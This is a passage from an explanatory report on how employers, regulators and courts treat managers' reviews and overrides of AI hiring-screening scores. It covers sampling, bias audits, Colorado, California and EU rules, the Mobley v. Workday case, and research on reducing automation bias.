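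0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 70) = 0.20 ± 0.094

The share of qualified people is therefore probably between 11% and 29%, or 74 to 206 of the 700, with 140 as the best estimate. At five minutes a file, the employer needs just under six hours to learn this, compared with 58 hours to read every file.

The result doesn't yet show whether the tool sorts applicants usefully. To find out, the employer could mix in 30 of the applications that passed, also chosen at random and without their scores. If the recruiters judge 21 of those 30 qualified (70%), the tool is useful, although its cutoff excludes many qualified applicants. If they judge only six qualified, the share is 20% on both sides of the cutoff, and the employer could have done as well by choosing the 300 names at random. Mixing the files also stops the recruiters from assuming that the tool rejected everyone in the pile.

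All these figures assume that the recruiters' judgement is correct, but recruiters will make some mistakes. Suppose they miss 20% of the qualified people and wrongly approve 10% of the unqualified ones. If *q* is the true share of qualified people, then the share they approve is 0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*). Setting this equal to 20% gives a *q* of about 14%, which means about 100 people are qualified instead of 140. The margin of error covers only the chance variation from random sampling, not these mistakes. If two recruiters judged each file separately, their disagreements would at least show how uncertain the standard is. Even a recruiter who read every CV perfectly couldn't tell how each person would have done the job.

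A sample of 70 is also too small to compare groups reliably. The tool rejected 330 men and 370 women, so the sample would contain about 33 men and 37 women. If four of the men and ten of the women turned out to be qualified, the shares would be 12% and 27%. This would suggest that the tool is more likely to reject qualified women than qualified men, but a gap of this size could still be due to chance. With 280 files and the same percentages, the evidence would be fairly convincing.

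### Why an employer still needs a bias audit

Even a complete override log can't replace an independent audit of the tool for bias. Managers may record the fewest overrides where they share the tool's bias. They also see one applicant at a time, so they can miss bias, which often shows only across hundreds. And they write the record themselves, even though their own judgement is in question. Under the 2026 bank guidance, objective experts should challenge a model, and they should be independent enough to criticise it and have the standing to get it changed. A manager under pressure to fill a post quickly is poorly placed to do that.

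An auditor can also test the tool directly. Roy and colleagues built résumés with known qualifications for 14 jobs, then separately changed the names to suggest different races, ethnicities and Indian castes. They found little or no bias from the names in any of the four models. But when a model compared two résumés, their order significantly affected which one it chose. Managers would be unlikely to discover this from their overrides, because they would normally see each pair in only one order.

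An audit of the tool alone has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out what managers do with the recommendations. A tool with an adverse impact ratio of 1.0 would pass, even if overrides lowered the employer's ratio to 0.76. To find where a gap arises, an auditor needs selection rates for all applicants before and after the overrides, and only the override record links the two.

The auditor can also use the stated reasons to decide what to test. If several managers have written that the tool failed to recognise a foreign degree, she can take 100 CVs, change only the country of the university, and measure how far the scores fall. The result would apply to every applicant with such a degree, including those whose files no manager opened.

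## What does the law ask of the person who can overrule?

Employers may soon need their override records for regulators as well as auditors. In Colorado, California and the European Union (EU), an applicant's rights can depend on whether someone really reviewed the tool's recommendation and could have changed the result. An employer that relies on a manager's review may have to show what the manager did.

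### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* became law on 14 May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers hiring, lending, housing and several other fields.

A screening tool falls under the Act if it "materially influences" a decision, which means its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending applicants. An employer that uses such a tool has to tell applicants in advance, explain the tool's role to those it turns down, and give them a chance to ask for human review. If the tool doesn't materially influence the decision, the employer has none of these duties.

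Much therefore depends on what a manager was thinking. If she saw a score of 41, read the CV and rejected the applicant, nobody can observe whether the score influenced her decision, and she may not know herself.

The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that address this problem through a presumption. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the main provisions for recruiters. If an employer reviews a tool's rank, score, classification or recommendation about someone before or during a decision, Rule 6.2 presumes that the output materially influenced the decision unless the employer proves otherwise.

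Earlier drafts were different. In August the attorney general's office proposed two alternative standards for public comment. Both contained a presumption that employers could rebut, but they required different amounts of evidence of independent judgement. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), the second would be easier for firms to satisfy, and the office chose it for its October draft.

The October draft presumed influence only if the output was also "consistent with the outcome" of the decision. Crenshaw (2026) objected to this condition on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw argued that a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption just by agreeing, so the draft would penalise accuracy and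 weaken the incentive to have people review decisions at all.

The adopted wording that Staney quotes omits the condition. Removing it answers part of the objection, since the presumption no longer depends on agreement with the tool, but it also broadens the presumption. For the manager who rejected 30 of the 300 applicants the tool had passed, the presumption would have applied to the 270 decisions in which she agreed with the tool under the October draft, but it applies to all 300 under the adopted rule.

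The 700 applicants the tool rejected don't need the presumption. Their scores decided the outcome without any manager's review, which seems to meet the Act's definition of material influence.

The Chamber wanted the attorney general to confirm that the Act doesn't cover simple cutoffs that people set in advance, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion. That argument is reasonable for a rule that every nurse must hold a licence. It is weaker for a rule that every applicant must score at least 60, because the tool's model determines who reaches that score, even though a person chose the number.

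### Proving that the review was real

An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who made the decision. According to Staney, the adopted rules list evidence that:

- she independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output
- she had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- she had the authority to conduct her own review
- she had the relevant expertise
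- the employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In Rule 6.3's hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because she saw the scores while deciding, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she hires the top person on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

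The law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes, advises employers that "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal." This would be a problem for the manager who cleared 300 files in an afternoon. She had the authority to reject anyone and may have known the job well, but her employer would have to argue that 48 seconds a file was all the time she reasonably needed.

Staney points out that employers bought these tools to speed up recruiting, and that the speed now counts against them. Recruiters have long recorded how quickly they filled a post, but seldom how they decided on a candidate.

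Most of the evidence on the list shows that a manager could have judged independently, but doesn't show that she did. Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues could read the CVs and were free to disagree with the biased tool, yet they largely copied it. A judgement that the manager recorded before she saw the score would be better evidence.

### What a rejected applicant can ask for

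Under the Colorado General Assembly's Act, an employer that doesn't rebut the presumption has 30 days after rejecting an applicant to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain how the applicant can get more information, correct inaccurate personal data and request "meaningful human review".

The Act requires the reviewer to have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and training in how to conduct the review. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not default to the tool's output. She also needs enough information to understand what the tool is for, its main limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the principal factors behind its output. Vendors don't have to reveal their source code or other trade secrets for this purpose.

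This is much closer to an internal appeal than a manager's override is, because the applicant can start it. As first proposed in August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would also have given her information for disputing the decision. Employers would have had to describe the roles of both the tool and any human reviewers. The draft's example was a notice telling a candidate that an automated score had counted equally with the scores of the employees who interviewed him. Employers would also have had to give specific reasons, rather than cite "internal standards or policies," and disclose any score that was one of the main reasons.

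The right to correct data doesn't extend to opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant whose foreign degree the tool failed to recognise can have the degree added if it was missing from the data. But if the data included it and the model gave it no weight, there is no factual error to correct, and she has to rely on human review.

The October draft would have let an applicant obtain the score itself by asking for her personal data. Crenshaw objected that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a proprietary model operates, and wanted employers to disclose only the kinds of data used to produce them. That might protect the vendor, but an applicant who doesn't know her score would find it harder to tell how much the tool hurt her.

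According to Staney, the adopted rules give the employer 15 days to answer a request for more information, 10 days to confirm a request for human review, and 45 days to complete the review. AI "may not assist" with the review. Suppose an employer rejects someone on 1 March and sends the notice on 31 March. If she requests a review the same day and the 45 days run from then, she may not hear the result until 15 May. Someone else could already have the job by then, unless the employer keeps a place open.

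Employers have to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law firm Ogletree Deakins asked what this would mean for an employer with hundreds or thousands of rejected applicants, and whether the answer would change if a tool had screened out only 15. If each review took half an hour, an employer with 700 rejected applicants would need 35 hours if one in ten asked for a review and 350 hours if all of them did.

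The lower figure is probably more accurate, since British employers told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely queried a decision. But many of those candidates may not have known they could, whereas candidates in Colorado would learn this from the notice.

### Objections and delays

Business groups have mostly complained about the Act's breadth and the time allowed to prepare for it. CCIA (2026), a trade association for communications and technology firms, argued that the Act sets its threshold significantly too low by covering any output that is more than a trivial factor. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, complained that businesses might have two months or less between learning the final requirements and having to follow them. In that time they would need to find and train qualified reviewers, give them access to primary evidence, and build a system for documenting the reviewers'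 work. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months.

The complaint about timing is fair, because the attorney general adopted the rules six weeks before the Act takes effect, and Staney reported on 3 December that they were not yet final. A hurried employer is also more likely to fill out the paperwork for a review than to do the review well.

EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the public hearing in October. Kerry Thornhill's comment, which Contestability published, proposed that employers record what human reviewers considered. An investigator could then check a claim of independent review against the evidence the reviewer had.

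Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Until 2030, he must generally give an employer 60 days to fix a violation before taking action if he thinks a fix is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. An applicant who never receives her 45-day review can complain to the state, but the Act gives her no new right to sue.

Enforcement is also on hold. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the 2024 law that this Act replaced. Staney reports that a court order in that case bars the state from enforcing the law until two weeks after the judge rules. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust, but the Chamber noted that this statement doesn't bind him.

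### California: review as a way out

California's privacy regulations give more weight to a manager's review. Businesses must comply with the provisions on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The regulations apply only to businesses that have revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing it (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's Act sets no minimum business size.

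The California regulations cover a tool only if it "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement has a three-part test. The reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret and use the output
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

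If a manager does all this for the 300 applicants she sees, the regulations don't apply to those decisions, even if the scores influenced her a good deal. In Colorado, the presumption would still apply and her employer would need evidence to rebut it. The same hiring process could therefore give applicants a right to human review in Denver but not in Los Angeles.

The 700 applicants whom nobody reviews are in a different position, because the tool has replaced human judgement altogether. California generally requires a business in this situation either to let people opt out of the automated process and use an alternative, or to offer an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

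But an employer doesn't have to offer either option if it uses a hiring tool solely to assess people's ability to perform the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. The people who most need an appeal may therefore not get one, although they still have rights to notice and to information about how the tool processed their data.

The exemption's importance will depend on what counts as a tool that works. An employer might struggle to defend software like Talenteria's, which scored identical CVs differently in Privacy International's tests. A tool that predicts how long someone will stay in a job may not qualify either, since staying isn't the same as being able to do the work. But a rejected applicant is unlikely to find such faults from one decision and would have no appeal in which to raise them.

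### Europe: more than a symbolic act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example.

An employer can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the applicant explicitly consents. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

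Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so employers have a reason to put a person in the process, and courts have a reason to ask what that person does. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the company's human reviews of drivers accused of fraud were little more than symbolic. Article 22 therefore applied, and the drivers were entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind the decisions.

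Under the ruling, a company can't avoid Article 22 simply by adding a human step, and it faces pressure to explain what its reviewers contributed. The ruling sets no minimum for how long a reviewer must spend on a case or how often she must disagree.

The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scored how likely people were to repay their debts. Lenders used the scores to decide on loans. The Court of Justice held that producing a score could itself be an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor's score could count as the decision about a job applicant even if a manager at the hiring company signed the rejection.

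It's hard to say when a manager draws "strongly" on a score. A court would need to look beyond her override rate, much as Colorado's rules do.

The EU's AI Act classifies tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, even when a manager carefully reviews their output. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits and interpret, disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the employer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

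These duties were to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026, but the EU's legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name. The provider must enable the people overseeing the tool to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on its output. Laux and Ruschemeier identify several problems with this unusual attempt to write a psychological concept into law.

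The duty to address automation bias falls mainly on providers. A vendor can change the screen that shows a score, but it doesn't decide how many files a recruiter has to review in a morning. Workload and several other causes of the bias are largely under the employer's control. Article 26 covers some of this through its requirements on training and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias.

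Awareness is also difficult to enforce. A regulator can check whether the vendor supplied a warning, but not easily whether a recruiter had it in mind when she rejected someone. Even if she did, the warning might not have helped, since the one Gaudeul and colleagues tested made no measurable difference.

Laux and Ruschemeier therefore question whether the Act should require only awareness of automation bias instead of regulating the risk itself. They propose that the technical standards that will accompany the Act refer to current research on the bias. This would give vendors more definite guidance, though the research on how to reduce the bias is incomplete.

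The four laws give a manager's review quite different effects:

| Law | What a genuine human review does for the employer | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's Act and rules | Helps it prove that the tool didn't materially influence the decision | Act applies from 1 January 2027, but enforcement is on hold |
| California's privacy regulations | Takes the decision outside the provisions on automated decisions | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |
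| GDPR, Article 22 | Can mean that the decision wasn't solely automated | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Meets part of a duty that applies in any case | Duties for hiring tools postponed to 2 December 2027 |

### Does the freedom to overrule shield anyone?

Vendors often point out that their customers make the final decision. An American lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, has tested whether this protects vendors from discrimination claims.

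Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. All of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, arguing that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it supplied software and its customers did the hiring.

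In July 2024, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed the main part of the case to continue. She held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated to its software their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She distinguished such software from a tool that applies an employer's criteria by rote, such as a spreadsheet for sorting applicants.

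In May 2025, Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over so they could join his age discrimination claim. Workday objected that its customers used the software differently and made their own decisions. Lin focused instead on whether Workday's recommendations disadvantaged older applicants in competing for the jobs. On that view, the tool could harm an applicant by ranking her low, even if a manager was free to choose her.

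In March 2026, Lin also rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. These rulings show that a vendor can't rely on the customer's right to overrule the software to end a case early, but they didn't decide whether the software discriminated.

That leaves the employer, which Mobley didn't sue. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* in 1982. Connecticut had used a written test to decide which employees could be considered for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. The state then promoted a higher share of Black candidates than of white candidates overall, and argued that the final result was fair. The court held that the final result didn't excuse the test, which had denied the people who failed it an equal opportunity to compete.

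The same reasoning would apply if an employer's tool rejected too many women and managers then favoured women among those who passed. The women the tool rejected would still have a claim, even if the final numbers looked balanced. The employer's best defence would be that the tool is properly related to the job, rather than that managers could correct its results later.

The Colorado General Assembly's Act explicitly provides that neither using an automated tool nor complying with the Act is a defence to a discrimination claim. If a tool contributed to unlawful discrimination, a court divides the fault between the vendor and the employer in proportion to each one's responsibility. A contract generally can't make one of them cover liability for the other's discrimination.

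A manager's independence can substantially affect how that blame is divided. The Act makes a vendor liable only if the employer used the tool as the vendor intended and the tool materially influenced the decision. An employer that shows its manager decided independently may escape the duties to notify applicants and offer them review, but this also strengthens the vendor's argument that any discrimination was the manager's. An employer facing a discrimination claim might therefore prefer to say that its manager relied on the score.

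### Overrides made for the record

Under Colorado's rules, a decision that goes against a tool's output can help rebut the presumption. Regulators have good reason to look at overrides, because managers who never disagree with a tool may not be reviewing its advice. But once overrides count as evidence, employers have a reason to produce them whether or not they improve decisions.

The rule's wording, as Staney quotes it, leaves some doubt about which decisions count. If the evidence must concern the applicant who is complaining about her rejection, it can only be a downward override, where the tool recommended her and the employer rejected her anyway. The employer would then be in a stronger position after rejecting someone the tool recommended than after rejecting someone the tool advised against. If overrides in other cases also count, the employer could show that it often disagrees with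 the tool, and would benefit from having examples to cite.

Such examples would be easy to produce. Suppose a manager has to choose 20 people to interview from a ranked list. She takes the first 18, skips the next two and takes the two after that. She can say she departed from the ranking in 10% of her choices, although she hasn't read a single CV. Her employer loses very little, since people ranked next to each other probably have similar prospects. The two applicants she skipped lose their interviews so that the records look better.

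Dell'Acqua's recruiters were usually wrong when they overruled the 85% accurate tool, so encouraging them to disagree more often would probably have made their decisions worse. This is the strongest part of the Chamber's case against treating agreement with suspicion, since a careful reviewer should agree with a good tool most of the time.

The Chamber's alternative would be only as good as the evidence that the manager had reviewed the information independently. Crenshaw wanted the rules to rely on the decision-maker's authority, understanding of the subject, independent review of relevant information, and ability to approve, change or reject the result. Only the independent review requires the manager to do anything. An employer can establish authority and ability with a job description, just as Uber could describe some of its staff as reviewers.

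An employer's written notes are harder to invent than a count of overrides, but a language model could now draft a plausible paragraph of reasons for each of 300 decisions in minutes. The ban on AI assistance that Staney describes applies to the review a rejected applicant requests, so it may not stop a manager from using AI to write up her original decision.

If the employer proves in rebuttal that the tool didn't materially influence a rejection, the applicant loses her right under the Act to an explanation and a second human review. Enough human involvement can also take a decision outside California's rules and Article 22 of the GDPR. This makes sense if the manager judged the case for herself, but if she only appeared to, the applicant gets neither an independent decision nor a way to appeal the one she received.

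An investigator would therefore have to look at which overrides a manager made as well as how many. If 28 of 30 overrides fall within a point or two of the cutoff and give the same stock reason, she may have made them only to appear to be exercising judgment. Genuine corrections should be more varied, and some should involve applicants who scored far from the cutoff. But many of the closest decisions are near the cutoff, so even a suspicious cluster would only justify reviewing the files.

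## How can an organisation make overrides more reliable?

An employer that wants overrides to correct errors, not just to be on record, can change what managers see, when they see it, how long they have to decide and who checks their decisions. Researchers have tested several of these changes, though mostly outside hiring.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only if four conditions hold. The manager who cleared 300 files in an afternoon falls short on most of them:

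| Condition | What it means | The manager with 300 files |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the result | Yes for the 300, no for the other 700 |
| Epistemic access | She understands the case, the tool and her options well enough to know when and how to step in | Doubtful at 48 seconds a file |
| Self-control | She can stay attentive, choose freely and act on her choice | Doubtful after a few hours |
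| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent mistaken or unfair decisions | Partly, since her main task is to fill the posts |

On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. So it is unfair to blame a manager who lacked the power or knowledge to prevent a bad decision, even if she signed it.

The fourth condition can be hard to meet in hiring. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who has to prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to correct an unfair result is to invite people who look less suitable, she can't do both.

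The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, adopts these four conditions in its guidance, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The guidance and the paper by Sterz and colleagues agree that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and that reviewers need enough time and practice with the system's failures. Both also suggest having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's output. But the EDPS took the conditions from Sterz and colleagues, so its agreement isn't independent confirmation. The guidance also restates self-control as the ability to override when appropriate, which is hard to distinguish from causal power.

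The EDPS places more emphasis on the organisation. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, a problem that no change to the advisers' screens would have fixed.

### Judging before seeing the score

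A manager who records her own view before seeing the tool's advice can compare the two. This order also makes it possible to measure how much the tool influences her, which is why *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used it in an experiment.

The evidence for making a judgment before seeing AI advice is encouraging but mixed. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers in China 12 classroom problems, half of them with misleading AI advice. Those who judged before seeing the advice had almost twice the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason for it when the advice was misleading, but did slightly worse when it was good. The slightly worse result could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with odds 40% lower.

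In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians diagnosed best when they received the AI's advice after making their own first diagnosis. They did less well when the advice came with the patient's information, and worst when they had no AI advice.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found a weaker benefit from judging a case before seeing the AI's assessment. In their study, 150 people in Spain assessed guilt in three criminal cases, and the AI was wrong about the last one. Of those who judged that case first, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's assessment. But once the first group saw the wrong assessment, only 43% gave the right final answer, which wasn't significantly better than the 34% who were right when they saw the assessment at the start.

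Judging first also seems to help least with the reviewers who need it most, those who don't enjoy mental effort. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and Malaya (2021) tested three kinds of cognitive forcing, a family of measures that make people think before accepting AI advice and that includes judging first. The three measures reduced misplaced reliance compared with simple explanations, but mostly helped people who enjoy mental effort. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), they also made people rely less on correct advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric risk decisions in which three cognitive forcing measures failed, particularly among people who don't enjoy mental effort.

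Experts may also resent the procedure. *The Devil's Advocate*, an experiment with 30 rehabilitation doctors, suggests that giving doctors advice after they have made their own judgement makes any contradiction more obvious, which senior experts in particular can find threatening.

### Reasons, grounds and second readers

Having to write down a reason tied to the job's requirements should make a manager examine the file more carefully. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to have this effect, but they warn that someone who has to file a report after every override may let a bad recommendation stand because she can't easily explain her doubts. An employer can reduce this problem by asking for a reason whether she accepts or overrides the recommendation. At one minute each, reasons for 300 decisions would take five hours.

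A stricter employer could allow overrides only on grounds from a fixed list, such as a fact the tool lacked or misread, and reject reasons like "not a good fit". The evidence for this is indirect. Loan officers in China added more value when they had information that was hard to put in a database, while managers with broad discretion to overrule a job test made worse hires. A fixed list will block some good overrides, and managers may learn to choose whichever permitted ground sounds closest.

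The EDPS also recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions, an arrangement known as the four-eyes principle. The second reviewer can either check the first reviewer's decision or judge the case without seeing the first decision. Judging the case separately takes more work to organise, but it stops the first decision from becoming another anchor.

Suppose two readers each miss 30% of the strong applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% will be missed by both. But if both readers tend to misjudge foreign degrees, the second will add little for applicants who hold them. The second reader should therefore come from another team, and preferably not be responsible for filling the post.

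### Discretion and time

Giving more freedom to reviewers with a good record makes sense if their skill lasts, as it seemed to among the bail judges. But it is hard to collect enough decisions with known outcomes. Test files with agreed answers can help, though slowly. If a manager gets 16 of 20 right, or 80%, her true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If she scored 80% on 200 test files, the range would narrow to about 74% to 85%.

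EU Policy Lab recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. An employer should score managers on correct decisions rather than override rates, because managers may change how often they override to look good. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) notes that a worker who always follows AI may seem lazy, and one who rarely does may seem hostile to technology.

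Protected time for reviewers addresses the time pressure that made the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* rely more on the AI. But the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study left much of their time unused, so an employer also has to change what it rewards. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. Its staff had the power to stop wrong debt notices, but their performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy.

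### Test cases and training

Airport security offers a model for keeping reviewers alert. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether they caught or missed one. Planted applications could give hiring managers similar feedback, which they otherwise lack, especially on wrongful rejections. But the applications must be believable, and experienced recruiters must agree on the right answers. Recruiters agree most easily on obvious cases, so a manager could pass every test and still struggle with difficult ones.

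The EDPS wants training to cover how the system works, examples of its failures and what to do about them. It cites research on industrial process control in which direct experience of failures reduced automation bias. Sterz and colleagues are more cautious, because studies have found inconsistent benefits from training.

Raising awareness alone has done little to make overrides in hiring more reliable. The written warning that Gaudeul and colleagues tested had no measurable effect, and taking an implicit association test didn't clearly help people resist a biased tool. Practice on real failures looks more promising, but it may also teach managers to distrust a tool that is usually right.

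### Explanations can raise misplaced trust

Explanations are meant to help managers spot bad scores, but in a hiring experiment with 752 people they had nearly the opposite effect (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025, *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*). Participants used ratings of education and experience to predict whether invented candidates would be hired. They recorded their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again.

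Halfway through, the participants also received a rating of each candidate's personality fit and learned that the AI didn't have it.

| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when they had private information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from private information, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Seeing the AI's reasoning made people less inclined to use information that only they had, even though they had already made their own judgment. The loss was only two or three points, and unlike real applications, those in the study were presented as ratings from 1 to 5. But the participants knew exactly what information the AI lacked, while a manager reading a fluent summary often won't know what is missing.

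Medicine offers a similar warning. The EDPS describes an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong treatment recommendations with simple explanations reduced accuracy.

Explanations can help if they make the algorithm's mistakes easy to spot. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced misplaced reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A manager can check "no forklift licence found" in seconds by looking for the licence, so that explanation is useful. "Limited leadership potential" doesn't help her, because she would have to assess the applicant from scratch.

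Most of these measures come from other fields:

| Measure | Where the best evidence comes from | Evidence from hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the score | Medicine, teacher training, mock criminal cases | No direct comparison of the two orders |
| Written reasons | Mostly argument | No direct test |
| Independent second reader | Practice in aviation and medicine | No direct test |
| Stated grounds | Lending | Indirect, from managers' exceptions to a job test |
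| Discretion based on record | Bail decisions | No direct test |
| Protected time | Pathology | Indirect, from recruiters who left time unused |
| Planted test cases | Airport security | Researchers have planted biased advice, but not as a safeguard |
| Training | Industrial process control | Warnings and a bias test did little |
| Explanations | Simulated hiring, medicine | Tested, with a small rise in misplaced trust |

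### A procedure for 1,000 applicants

The employer whose tool passes 300 applicants and rejects 700 could combine several of these measures. Suppose the employer allows five minutes to read each file and give a reason.

1. **Check the tool's results.** Before anyone reads a file, an analyst outside the recruiting team compares the tool's pass rates for different groups.
2. **Assemble the files.** Software mixes the 300 applications that passed with the 100 closest below the cutoff, 60 drawn at random from the other 600, and 20 test files to which the tool has given the wrong result. It hides names, photographs and scores.
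3. **First reading.** The manager reads all 480 files and decides whether to advance each applicant, citing a job requirement. This takes 40 hours, or ten working days at four hours a day.
4. **Second reading.** Software finds the files where she and the tool disagree. Suppose there are 100, made up of 60 that passed, 20 just below the cutoff, four from the random sample and 16 test files. A recruiter from another team reads these and 20 files on which the manager and the tool agreed, without seeing the scores or the manager's decisions. The 120 files take ten hours.
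5. **Settling disputes.** If the two readers agree, their decision stands, whatever the tool recommended. Suppose they differ on 30 files. The head of recruitment reads both sets of reasons before looking at the score, then decides. At ten minutes each, this takes five hours.
6. **Feedback and appeals.** The software removes the test files and shows both readers how they did. The employer tells rejected applicants how to request a review.

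The manager never sees a score before deciding, because the results from Agudo and colleagues suggest that a wrong score could undo a good first judgement. The tool can still draw attention to her mistakes by triggering a second reading. If the tool uses information that isn't in the application, such as skills test results, the readers should see it too.

The total is 55 hours, compared with the manager's original four. Reading all 1,000 applications once would take about 83 hours, so the tool still saves roughly a third of the work. Requests for review would add to both totals.

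In the earlier example, 35 of the 700 rejected applicants deserved an interview. This procedure could find the 15 near the cutoff and, on average, two of the other 20. The remaining 18 would still have to ask for a review.

The employer should decide in advance what would make it stop using the tool, and give that decision to someone whose targets don't depend on filling posts quickly. It could suspend the cutoff if:

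- the adverse impact ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is too large to be a likely result of chance
- the readers would advance six or more of the 60 applicants in the random sample
- the same fault, such as an unrecognised qualification, appears in two or more files. The employer could then limit the suspension to applications with that feature.

If 20 of the 600 applicants in the pool for the random sample deserve an interview, the chance of finding six or more of them in the sample is less than 2%, so false alarms should be rare. But if 60 deserve one, the test would catch the problem only a little more than half the time, so a tool that passes once could still be rejecting many good applicants.

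This employer's tool would fail the first check. Its adverse impact ratio is 0.76, and with 500 people in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The employer would have to suspend the cutoff before the manager opened a file, and read all 1,000 applications until it found the cause.

### Repair the tool or supervise it?

An employer in that position may wonder why it should supervise the tool at all. Green (2021) makes the standard objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, arguing that people often can't do the oversight that policies expect of them, and that the policies let vendors and agencies shirk accountability for the harm their algorithms cause. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says that overseers work to "a tight schedule" with many cases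 to review.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way to regulate government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review and approve the plan through a democratic process. A private employer could require the same justification and evidence before buying a tool, although it has no electorate to consult.

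This objection is very strong for bias across a whole group. Repairing the tool helps every applicant it would have wrongly rejected, while a manager helps only those whose files she reads. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms and the two together. People assisted by an algorithm did best in only 16 of them. The EDPS says that human oversight can't fully address a system's inherent flaws. It thinks employers should reject some tools outright, such as those that claim to recognise applicants' emotions.

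Some mistakes show only in individual cases. Even a tool with no bias between groups may have no record that an applicant's last three employers went bankrupt. One puzzling rejection may be the first sign of a fault that needs repair.

McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring game supports this reply. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, and the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Either fact alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right. Participants without advice got 70% right, and those advised by an ordinary predictive algorithm got 76%.

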